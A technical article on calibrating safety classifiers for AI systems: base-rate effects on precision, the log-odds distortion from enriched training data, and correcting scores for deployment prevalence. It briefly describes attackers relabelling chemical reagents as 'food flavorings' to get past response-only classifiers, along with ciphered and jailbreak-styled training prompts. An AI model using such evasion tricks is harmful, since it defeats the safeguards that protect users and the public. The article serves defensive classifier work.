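# Calibrating safety classifiers when harmful content is far rarer in deployment than in training

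## What safety classifiers do and why their targets are rare

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores a prompt, a response, a conversation or an image for harmful content or for misuse of an AI system. Social platforms use these models to find hate speech or abuse imagery in users' posts, and AI companies use them to catch people seeking help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. When a score passes a threshold, the classifier flags the item, and the service blocks a reply, sends the item to a human reviewer or, in serious cases, closes an account.

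Calibration concerns whether those scores can be read as probabilities. Developers usually train and test a classifier on data in which harmful examples are common, often half of the total, then run it on traffic in which perhaps one item in ten thousand is harmful. A classifier that looks nearly perfect on the test data can be wrong about almost everything it flags in traffic, because even a small error rate on the many harmless items can produce far more false alarms than there are harmful items to catch. Doctors found the same problem long ago when they screened healthy people for rare diseases.

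### The classifiers in use

Platforms that host users' text and pictures rely on moderation models. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one that outside developers can use for free. It takes text or an image and returns one overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and sexual content involving minors. The developer decides what to do with the results. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists Google's Content Safety API among the tools for finding child abuse material. That API gives each image or video a priority for human review.

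Guard models do similar work inside a conversation with a large language model. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, distinguish prompt classification, which checks the user's input, from response classification, which checks the model's reply. Most guard models first label the text safe or unsafe, then name a category of harm. The service can then reject the prompt or withhold the response. For image generators, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes text classifiers that screen the request, image classifiers that screen uploaded pictures, and a last check on the finished image before the user sees it.

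A classifier that sees only the response can miss harm that is clear only from the prompt. For example, attackers have told a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that its answer looks like a recipe when read without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which scores the response together with the prompt. Paid attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair of separate classifiers. This is roughly half the rate, though the counts are small.

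Checking every exchange with a second language model takes a lot of computation, and probes need far less. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations, at every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input, and the simplest kind computes a weighted sum of them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has put probes of this type into Gemini. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe that updates its score at every token and keeps information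 from earlier tokens, so it can raise an alarm in the middle of a reply.

Some misuse shows only across many exchanges. For example, ten thousand requests for political comments from one account may be an influence operation, even though each request is harmless on its own. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a monitor for such cases. A language model summarises each interaction, then looks for patterns across the summaries.

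Companies often chain these tools into a cascade. A reasoning model that checks content against a written policy is slow, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what its internal reasoning model should assess, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the Constitutional Classifiers++ system, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a larger classifier. A flag at the first stage of a cascade causes the user only a slight delay.

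Later flags have more serious consequences. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can add instructions that steer the model's answer, stop the answer, warn the user or terminate the account. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an intermediate step, in which the system hands a request to a less capable model when a biology classifier flags it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users that its monitors might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, a total that also covers breaches of its commercial terms and regional limits. In the same months, a classifier led to 2,018 of its reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child abuse material.

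### Rates, scores and thresholds

In a small example, a forum receives 1,000 messages, of which 20 are harmful. The prevalence, or base rate, is the share of all items that are harmful, here 2 percent. A classifier flags 25 messages, of which 15 are harmful and 10 are not.

The classifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items it flags (15 out of 20, or 75 percent). Other fields call this recall or sensitivity. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items it flags (10 out of 980, or about 1 percent). Medical papers more often report specificity, which is one minus the FPR. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that are harmful (15 out of 25, or 60 percent).

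People often confuse a false positive rate of 1 percent with a 1 percent chance that a flag is wrong. On the forum, 40 percent of the flags are wrong. The false positive rate is the number of mistaken flags divided by the number of harmless messages, which far outnumber the flags.

Behind each flag is a score, a number between 0 and 1 that people often read as the probability of harm. Many guard models produce it as a by-product of choosing a word. The language model assigns a raw value z to each of the two possible verdicts, and Liu and colleagues convert the pair into a probability:

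p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

If "unsafe" has a raw value two points above "safe", the score is about 0.88.

The threshold is the score above which an item is flagged. A message that scores 0.88 is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.95. Raising the threshold never adds flags and can remove correct ones as well as mistaken ones, so every choice trades misses against false alarms. Adjusting that tradeoff also requires scores that are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and found that 99.8 percent of its scores were zero or one. With false positives limited to 1 percent, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall, because so few scores fell in between that moving the threshold changed few of its flags.

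A classifier is calibrated when its scores match how often items are harmful, so that 80 percent of the items it scores at 0.8 are harmful. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. It groups predictions by the model's confidence in its verdict, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Liu and colleagues measured it for nine guard models on public benchmarks. The best model for prompts had an average error of 14.4 percent, and the best for responses had 11.4 percent. The models were typically overconfident.

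Good calibration does not by itself make a classifier useful. On a forum where 2% of messages are harmful, a model that gave every message a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell harmful messages from harmless ones. Calibration also depends on the dataset, so a model that is well calibrated at one prevalence of harmful content can be poorly calibrated at another.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

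Take N items with a given prevalence. The harmful ones number N × prevalence, and the classifier flags a fraction TPR of them. The harmless ones number N × (1 − prevalence), and it flags a fraction FPR of those. Precision is the first group of flags divided by both groups together, and N cancels:

precision = (TPR × prevalence) / (TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence))

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given harm into the probability of harm given a flag.

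Consider a service with 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its classifier has a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. Each day it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations and 99,990 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones. Precision is 900 out of 100,890, or about 0.9 percent. A reviewer who read the flagged conversations in random order would find about one harmful conversation in every 112.

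On a test set of 10,000 conversations, half of them harmful, the same classifier flags 4,500 harmful conversations and 50 harmless ones, so its precision is 98.9 percent. The model, its threshold and both error rates are the same as before.

Raising the true positive rate would hardly help the service, because precision would rise only to about 1 percent even if the classifier caught all 1,000 harmful conversations. Precision depends mainly on the false positive rate, as the table shows for a constant true positive rate of 90 percent.

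| Prevalence | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

When harm is rare, precision depends almost entirely on the ratio between prevalence and the false positive rate. If harmful items become a hundred times rarer, the false positive rate has to fall about a hundredfold to keep precision the same. For half of the service's flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless conversations.

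Published figures follow the same pattern. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical defence with the same rates, applied to 100,000 interactions, 10 of them attacks. The defence stops 9 attacks and interrupts about 1,000 harmless interactions. Prevalence can also change which tool is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several detectors. At a prevalence of 1 percent, the single detector's precision was 57 percent and the ensemble's was 13 percent, because the ensemble's false positive rate was more than nine times as high. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as moderators, a different model had the lowest overall cost of errors when harmful content made up 5 percent or less of the total.

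Deployed systems can flag much less than 1 percent of traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the Constitutional Classifiers++ system on a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal. At that rate, it would refuse 5,000 of 10 million conversations. If 1 in 10,000 conversations were harmful, at most 1,000 of those refusals could be correct, so precision would be at most 20 percent.

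Precision in deployment depends on the false positive rate on the deployment's own harmless traffic, which may differ from the rate on a test set. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built detects 93.1 percent of harmful passages at a threshold that flags at most 5 percent of benign validation records. On ordinary traffic, a 5 percent rate would be far too high, producing about 500,000 false flags a day for the service above. But the benign records were deliberately difficult, and the rate on everyday conversations may well be lower.

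### Why training data and traffic differ

Training a classifier to recognise harmful content takes thousands of varied examples, which are hard to collect from ordinary traffic. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, labellers would have to read 10 million to collect 1,000 harmful ones.

Because harmful items are rare in deployment, developers enrich their data so that it contains a higher share of them. One way is to select samples for labelling that are likely to be harmful. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a first model, trained on 6,000 public examples, scored 500,000 samples of production traffic, and its scores guided the selection. About 40 percent of the selected samples had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4 percent of random ones. Training on the selected samples also produced a better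 classifier in every category than training on random ones.

Even the 3.4 percent is far above 1 in 10,000. It covers broad categories such as sexual content, which alone made up 1.49 percent of the random samples. Prevalence depends heavily on what counts as harmful and who uses the service, and estimating it is a separate problem. Requests for help with a biological weapon are so much rarer that selecting from traffic may never yield enough of them.

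For such targets, developers write the training data themselves or have a model write it. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about making bioweapons and half harmless. Claude models generated all the prompts from a written set of rules, and further steps disguised some with ciphers, other languages or known jailbreak templates. If 1 in 10,000 real prompts were harmful, a random sample of 70,000 would contain only about seven harmful ones, too few for a model to learn much from. When the researchers estimated what their classifiers would cost to run, they counted only harmless inputs because they assumed that harmful ones are a negligible fraction of real traffic. That assumption is sensible, since most people who use a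 chatbot have no interest in weapons.

Weighting has a similar effect to adding examples. Alfano and colleagues give harmful and benign passages equal total weight in training, whatever their numbers, so the probe learns as if half of its material were harmful. Kramár and colleagues adjust in the opposite direction when they choose a threshold. Because attacks are so rare, they count an error rate on ordinary harmless traffic ten times as heavily as the same rate of missed attacks. This changes the threshold but not the scores, so a score of 0.8 from a probe trained on a half-harmful dataset still does not mean an 80 percent chance of harm in traffic.

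## How enriched training data distorts a classifier's scores

A classifier learns from its training data what harmful content looks like and how common it is. Enrichment gives it more harmful examples to learn from, but makes harmful content look far more common than it is in deployment. In the simplest case, the resulting error in log-odds is the same for every item and depends only on the prevalence of harmful content in training and in deployment.

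### Ways to make harmful examples common

Suppose a developer has 100,000 labelled messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Random oversampling copies harmful messages until there are 99,000, as many as the harmless ones. Random undersampling keeps the 1,000 harmful messages and a random 1,000 of the harmless ones. Both methods raise the model's prior, its probability of harm before accounting for a message's features, from 1 percent to 50 percent.

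Class weights have the same effect as enriching the training data, without changing the data. Training reduces a loss, which measures how badly the model's scores fit the labels, and the developer can multiply each harmful message's part of that loss by 99. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a suicide model with weights of 124/125 for people who died by suicide and 1/125 for everyone else, so the model learned as if half of the people in its data had died by suicide.

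SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new examples instead of copying existing ones. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) describes how the method takes a case from the rarer class, finds its nearest neighbours in that class (five in that study), and creates new cases at random points on the lines between the case and those neighbours. The prior rises as before, but the new cases also change what the rarer class looks like. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) warns that SMOTE can produce patients with unrealistic combinations of values. The problem is worse with text, since there may be no real message halfway between two others.

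For the rarest harms, a model generates the examples from written rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, use one with no training in harmlessness and filter out any refusals. They also add red-team data, meaning deliberate attacks on the system, by giving a model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asking it for new ones. Their pool of harmless examples comes from outside contractors and contains no real users' traffic. The prevalence in such a dataset is simply the mix that the developers chose, which was an even split of about 70,000 prompts in the early version that Cunningham and colleagues used to train their low-cost monitors. (Generated attacks may also differ in kind from real misuse, which is a separate problem.)

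### Where the constant error comes from

Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes to minimise binary cross-entropy, also known as log loss. A harmful item with score p has a loss of −log(p), and a harmless one has a loss of −log(1 − p). Confident mistakes therefore produce large losses. A harmless item adds about 0.1 to the loss if it scores 0.1, but 2.3 if it scores 0.9.

Now take all the training items that share the same features, and let q be the fraction of them that are harmful. If the model gives them all the score p, their average loss is

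−q log(p) − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Expected log loss is lowest when the score p equals q, the share of similar training items that are harmful, because its derivative with respect to p is zero there. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) places log loss among the proper scoring rules, a family of measures that all reach their minimum at the true probabilities. But when a model is trained this way, those are the true probabilities for the training data.

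Bayes' rule separates q into evidence about the item and the prior. It is simplest in odds, which are p/(1 − p):

odds of harm = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common these features are among harmful items than among harmless ones. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of harm = log(likelihood ratio) + log(prior odds)

Copying, discarding or weighting items by class changes only the log prior odds. In an evenly split dataset, the prior odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. If 1 in 1,000 items in deployment is harmful, the prior odds are 1/999, with a natural logarithm of −6.9. A model trained on the evenly split data therefore gives log-odds that are 6.9 too high for every item.

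Counting gives the same result. Suppose that 9 percent of the harmful prompts in the 70,000 mention a certain pathogen, and 1 percent of the harmless ones do. The pathogen then appears in 3,150 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones, so a model that looks only at this feature learns to give prompts that mention it a score of 0.9. At the same rates, in a million real prompts of which 1,000 are harmful, the pathogen appears in 90 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones. The chance that a prompt mentioning it is harmful is therefore 90 in 10,080, or about 0.9 percent.

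The table gives the real chance of harm behind scores from a model trained on evenly split data.

| Score | Harm in 1 of 100 items | Harm in 1 of 1,000 | Harm in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, an item needs a score of 0.999 to be as likely harmful as not. Cunningham and colleagues assumed only that harmful inputs are a negligible share of real traffic, so we can't calculate the constant error in their monitors' log-odds. It would be 9.2 if 1 prompt in 10,000 were harmful and 13.8 if 1 in a million were.

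This argument holds only if the developer enriches by label alone. OpenAI's moderation team instead used a first model's scores to choose traffic for labelling. This selection depends on an item's features, so among items with the same features, the harmful share is the same in the sample as in traffic. In principle, the scores of a classifier trained on the sample therefore need no correction, even though harm is much more common there than in traffic. In practice, no model fits perfectly, and Heiser and colleagues note that an imperfect classifier can still perform worse when the mix of features changes.

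A score can also fail to be a probability for reasons unrelated to the prior. One of the better probes in the low-cost study is trained on activations averaged over a whole prompt, but in use it scores each token separately, smooths the scores along the text and reports the highest value. At any prevalence, that value need not equal the share of harmful prompts among those that receive it, so the constant describes only part of this probe's error.

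### What still works and what breaks

Adding the same constant to every item's log-odds doesn't change the items' order, so in the ideal case a model trained on enriched data ranks traffic exactly as well as one trained at the true prevalence. Any threshold on one model's scores has a corresponding threshold on the other's that flags the same items, with the same true and false positive rates.

The distortion therefore does not affect the results of Cunningham and colleagues. They compared monitors by the area under a curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, concentrating on false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 percent. That measure depends only on how a monitor ranks inputs. Their two-stage design, in which they varied the fraction of inputs that a monitor using little compute passes to one using more, also depends only on ranking.

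Treating the score as a probability leads to errors, most commonly through a threshold of 0.5. When the training data is evenly split, this threshold flags every item whose features are even slightly more typical of harmful content than of harmless content. If 1 in 10,000 real items is harmful, an item that scores 0.5 has a 0.01 percent chance of being harmful. The informative scores lie very close to 1, where rounding can erase the differences between them. A system that stores two decimal places records 1.00 both for an item with a 9 percent chance of harm (a score of 0.999) and for one with a 91 percent chance (0.99999).

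Enriched training data also inflates estimates of how many items are harmful. When scores are calibrated, their sum over a day's traffic estimates that number. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations gives harmful ones an average score of 0.98 and harmless ones 0.02. Over 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, its scores add up to about 201,000.

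Decisions that weigh costs also need accurate probabilities. A bank that investigates a payment only when the expected loss exceeds the cost of checking it must know how likely fraud is. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection by using Calibrated Probabilities* (2014) points out that this method saves money, but that its estimates must match the real probability of fraud as well as separate fraudulent payments from honest ones.

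Scores for different kinds of harm may also stop being comparable. Suppose a harassment classifier is trained on a random sample of traffic, and a weapons classifier is trained on evenly split data for a harm found in 1 of 10,000 items. A harassment score of 0.5 then means a 50 percent chance of being harmful, while a weapons score of 0.9 means a 0.09 percent chance. A review queue sorted by score would put the weapons item first, although the harassment item is more than 500 times as likely to be harmful. That order would come from how the training data was sampled, even though reviewers may well want to see possible weapons cases first because the harm is so severe.

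### Experiments on rebalanced data

Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine, where researchers often rebalance data on rare outcomes before training a model to predict a patient's risk. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this practice with simulated patients. They varied the training set size, the number of predictors and the outcome frequency (30, 10 or 1 percent) to create 24 scenarios, and ran each 2,000 times. In every run, they fitted logistic regression, which computes log-odds as a weighted sum of the predictors, to the original data and to data rebalanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE.

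The study's main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to a model's log-odds to make them correct on average. It is negative when scores are too high, so it measures the error derived above almost directly. Models trained on the original data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03. After rebalancing, the medians were −4.5 or lower when 1 percent of patients had the outcome, compared with the −4.6 predicted by the theory.

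Andersen and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight types of model on ten real datasets covering 605,842 patients. The next table lists the predicted constant alongside intercepts from both studies.

| Outcome and study | Share with outcome | Rebalancing method | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated event, van den Goorbergh | 1% | All three | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| Ovarian cancer, van den Goorbergh | 19% | All three | −1.4 | −1.3 to −1.5 |
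| Coronary disease, Andersen | 11% | All three | −2.1 | −2.05 to −2.12 |
| Surviving sepsis, Andersen | 93% | All three | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Death in intensive care, Andersen | 4.6% | Undersampling | −3.0 | −3.2 |
| Death in intensive care, Andersen | 4.6% | Oversampling | −3.0 | −0.9 |
| Death in intensive care, Andersen | 4.6% | SMOTE | −3.0 | −0.4 |

The sepsis figure is positive because most patients survived and rebalancing made survival look rarer than it was. The agreement is close down to the undersampled intensive-care model.

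The last two rows, which come from gradient boosting, do not fit the pattern. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees and can capture fine detail. This is probably why it can single out the copied or interpolated patients and give them high scores without raising the scores of real patients who resemble them. The average error is then smaller, but the error is no longer constant. The calibration slope is 1 when scores are spread correctly and lower when they are too extreme. For the intensive-care model, it fell from 0.87 on the original data to 0.66 after oversampling.

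In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested more flexible models in 18 simulated scenarios, with the outcome in 50, 20 or 2 percent of patients. They generated 2,000 datasets for each scenario and trained 30 models on every dataset, using each of six algorithms with four rebalancing methods and with no rebalancing. Rebalancing did not improve average calibration in any scenario, and on imbalanced data it usually made the models overestimate risk.

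Removing the constant from the log-odds afterwards did not always restore calibration, because it leaves the calibration slope unchanged. When 2 percent of patients had the outcome, the slope for XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, fell from 0.84 without rebalancing to 0.25 with oversampling and 0.22 with SMOTE. In the simulations, the random forest, which averages many decision trees, often stayed well calibrated after oversampling. But on records from intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, every rebalanced model, including the random forest, overestimated the risk of death.

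When rebalancing appears to fix a classifier, the problem is often a badly chosen threshold. In the simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues with a 1 percent outcome, models trained on the original data typically detected no cases at a threshold of 0.5, because few patients in such a population have a risk above 50 percent. In the ovarian cancer data, lowering the threshold to the prevalence of 0.19 had about the same effect as rebalancing and keeping the threshold at 0.5. Both gave a sensitivity of roughly 70 to 75 percent and a specificity in the mid-70s.

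The researchers also measured the clinical value of acting on the models' risk estimates, counting unnecessary treatment as a harm. Treating every patient whose risk the rebalanced models put above 30 percent was worse than treating nobody.

Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, reached similar conclusions through a mathematical analysis, simulations and data from a stroke trial. Rebalancing the classes led to very poor calibration. Using a formula to undo the change in prior generally improved calibration without making the ranking worse.

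These results support the derivation, but they come from settings that differ from those of safety classifiers. The simulated models had between 3 and 24 predictors, while a probe reads thousands of activations, and none of the three studies whose figures are quoted above included an outcome rarer than 1 percent. The change of prior follows from the mathematics at any prevalence, but the size of the additional errors in large language models is less certain.

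### When enrichment helps

Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data whenever possible. This is hardly possible for the rarest kinds of misuse, because ordinary traffic contains too few harmful examples.

The clinical experiments also tested a narrower range of methods than AI companies use. They copied or reweighted data from the same patients, which adds no information about the disease, or discarded healthy patients, which loses some. AI companies also add new harmful examples, found in traffic or written for training, which can teach a classifier about forms of harm that would otherwise be missing from its training data. The medical results therefore do not contradict the gains from selected samples in OpenAI's moderation experiment, which are evidence for gathering new examples.

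Enrichment also makes training more efficient. The lightweight monitors trained on about 2,200 batches of 32 prompts each. When half the prompts are harmful, a batch contains 16 harmful prompts on average, but at the natural rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one batch in 310 would contain any.

The loss also gives a weak training signal when harm is rare. If one text in 10,000 is harmful, a model that ignores the text and always predicts 0.0001 has an average log loss of only about 0.001, so learning to recognise harm can reduce the loss by at most that much. On evenly split data, the best constant prediction has a loss of 0.69, nearly 700 times as much, so the training signal for learning features that distinguish harmful from harmless text is much stronger. This argument rests on arithmetic, and the clinical studies did not test it, since their models received ready-made predictors.

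Whether rebalancing improves the ranking, even without new examples, is a more delicate question. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, worked out a condition for undersampling, with card fraud as their motivating case. If p is an item's true probability and β is the fraction of harmless items kept, undersampling changes the probability to

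p_s = p / (p + β(1 − p))

This is the constant shift in log-odds again, written in probabilities, where it stretches some differences and squeezes others. If β is 0.01, differences between items near p = 0.001 become about 80 times larger, while differences near p = 0.5 become about 25 times smaller. The crossover is at about 9 percent. Larger differences make it harder for random errors in the model's estimates to put two items in the wrong order. But training on fewer items makes those errors larger. Undersampling therefore improves the ranking only where the stretch exceeds the growth in the estimates' standard deviation:

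β / (p + β(1 − p))² > √(variance with undersampling / variance without it)

They tested the condition on synthetic data in which 5 percent of items were positive, measuring how well each model's ranking agreed with the true one (1 is perfect agreement). The condition held for 89 percent of test items, and among these, balancing the data by undersampling raised agreement from 0.30 to 0.75. When 25 percent of items were positive, the condition held for only 66 percent of test items, and among the rest, agreement fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87. On real datasets, the share of items that stood to gain ranged from under half to over 80 percent. The researchers found no reason to make a perfectly even split the default. They also warned that the condition is hard to use in practice because it requires the true probabilities, which the classifier is meant to estimate.

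The benefit also depends on the algorithm. Carriero and colleagues measured ranking by AUC, the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. These are the medians from one of their scenarios, in which 2 percent of patients had the outcome.

| Algorithm | No rebalancing | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
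| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The support vector machine, which fits a boundary between the classes, gained the most, but only enough to match logistic regression on the original data. Logistic regression gained nothing. This fits the theory, because its errors arise in the log-odds, so when undersampling stretches the differences between low probabilities, it stretches the errors too. A linear probe has the same form as logistic regression, so if a developer already has enough harmful examples, weighting them more heavily is unlikely to improve ranking on its own.

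A classifier's AUC can also rise while its ranking of the highest-scoring cases gets worse. In the largest dataset that Andersen and colleagues examined, 3.7 million blood-glucose readings from intensive care, undersampling raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. But the area under its precision-recall curve, which depends much more on the highest-scoring cases, fell from 0.22 to 0.19. A safety classifier flags only a small fraction of traffic, so an improvement lower down the ranking would be of little use.

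## Correcting scores for a known deployment rate

Enrichment by label raises every item's log-odds by the same constant, so subtracting that constant corrects for the enrichment. Calculating the constant requires the share of harmful items in the training data, which the developer chose, and the share in deployment, which someone has to estimate, for example by labelling a sample of traffic.

### The formula

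The correction multiplies the model's odds of harm by a ratio of prior odds:

corrected odds = model's odds × (deployment prior odds / training prior odds)

In logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition:

corrected log-odds = model's log-odds + log(deployment prior odds / training prior odds)

Suppose that 20 percent of a classifier's training data is harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 items in deployment. The prior odds of harm are 0.25 in training and 1/999 in deployment. The ratio of deployment odds to training odds is about 0.004, and its natural logarithm is −5.52. The table applies this correction to four items.

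| Score | Log-odds | Corrected log-odds | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1.39 | −6.91 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | −3.32 | 1 to 28 | 3.5% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | −0.93 | 1 to 2.5 | 28% |
| 0.9995 | 7.60 | 2.08 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

The first row is a check on the correction. A score of 0.20 equals the training prevalence, so the item's features are no evidence either way, and its corrected probability is the deployment prevalence.

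A mistake in the estimated deployment rate affects every corrected score. If harm were half as common, at 1 in 2,000, all the corrected odds would be about twice as high as they should be, and the item that scored 0.99 would have a 17 percent chance of being harmful instead of 28 percent.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the two-class version as a theorem. With b for the training prevalence, b′ for the deployment prevalence and p for the score, it can be written as

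p′ = (p × b′/b) / (p × b′/b + (1 − p) × (1 − b′)/(1 − b))

The theorem concerns true probabilities, so it holds for any kind of classifier whose scores are correct at the training prevalence. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) corrects scores for any number of classes by multiplying each class's score by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

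They tested this on artificial data with 20 features. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases from each of two classes, then ran it on test sets in which the first class made up between 10 and 90 percent of cases. At 10 percent, correcting with the true priors raised accuracy from 90.1 to 94.0 percent. At 50 percent, the same balance as in training, accuracy stayed at 87.0 percent.

Social scientists use the same correction in logistic regression. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied events such as wars. In their records of pairs of countries, one per pair and year since the Second World War, only 1,042 of 303,814 pairs were at war. They advised researchers to collect every war and a small random sample of peaceful pairs, fit an ordinary logistic regression, then subtract this from its intercept:

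ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

Here τ is the share of wars in the full population and ȳ is their share in the sample. If the sample has as many peaceful pairs as wars, the correction is 5.67. The other coefficients need no change. King and Zeng trace the method to epidemiology and econometrics in the 1970s. A linear probe is a logistic regression on a model's activations, so its developers can make the same correction by changing only the intercept.

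The formula requires that, within both the harmful and harmless classes, each combination of features be as common in deployment as in training. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) derives a more general formula with an extra factor for each class, which measures how much more or less common an item's features have become within that class. When only the prevalence changes, these factors equal 1 and the general formula reduces to the simple one.

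Heiser and colleagues analyse a way to set the constant without knowing the training prevalence. It multiplies every item's odds by the number that makes the average score equal the true share of harmful items. If that share is known exactly, the adjustment never increases log loss on the data, whatever kind of shift occurred. In their experiments, similar adjustments usually helped even when the share was approximate.

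Subtracting a constant from the probabilities themselves works badly for rare harms. If scores average 0.02 on traffic in which 0.01 percent of items are harmful, making the average match the true rate means subtracting 0.0199 from each score, which makes every score below 0.0199 negative.

### Where to make the correction

Shifting the output by a constant after training is the simplest option. It takes almost no computation, and when the deployment rate changes, the developer only has to change the constant. The alternatives are to build the correction into the training loss or into a later calibration step.

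Importance weights are one way to change the loss. Each harmful training item gets a weight of b′/b, and each harmless one gets (1 − b′)/(1 − b). For evenly split data and a deployment rate of 1 in 10,000, the weights are 0.0002 and about 2, so about 10,000 harmful examples have the same total weight as one harmless example. This gives the right prior but discards the strong training signal that was a main reason for enriching the data.

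Logit adjustment keeps that signal. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues developed it in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment* (2020) for datasets where a few classes have most of the examples. In the data for *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022), for instance, the most common species had 6,472 images and the rarest had 5. One version of the method subtracts the logarithm of each class's training frequency from the class's raw output (its logit) after training. The other adds that logarithm to the logit while computing the loss, then leaves it out when the model is in use.

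Both versions remove the training prior, so that rare species count as much as common ones. A safety classifier needs a very unequal prior instead, and *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) notes that any desired prior can replace the equal one. If the training data is evenly split and the deployment rate is 1 in 10,000, the developer would add 9.2 to the model's log-odds when computing the loss. To fit the labels, the model would then have to learn log-odds that are 9.2 lower, which are correct for deployment.

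For logistic regression with a fitted intercept, adding a constant inside the loss gives the same model as shifting the output afterwards, because the intercept absorbs the constant. Importance weights give the same result if the model can represent the true probabilities and is trained on unlimited data. Real models only approximate those probabilities, so the weights affect which items they fit best. King and Zeng report that weighting can do better than the intercept correction when the sample is large and the model has the wrong form, and is slightly less efficient otherwise. They prefer weighting in most cases, provided that researchers correct its standard errors.

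That advice works better for regressions with a few variables than for large neural networks. A network that can fit every training example perfectly ends up with almost no loss to weight, so the weights may barely change the result.

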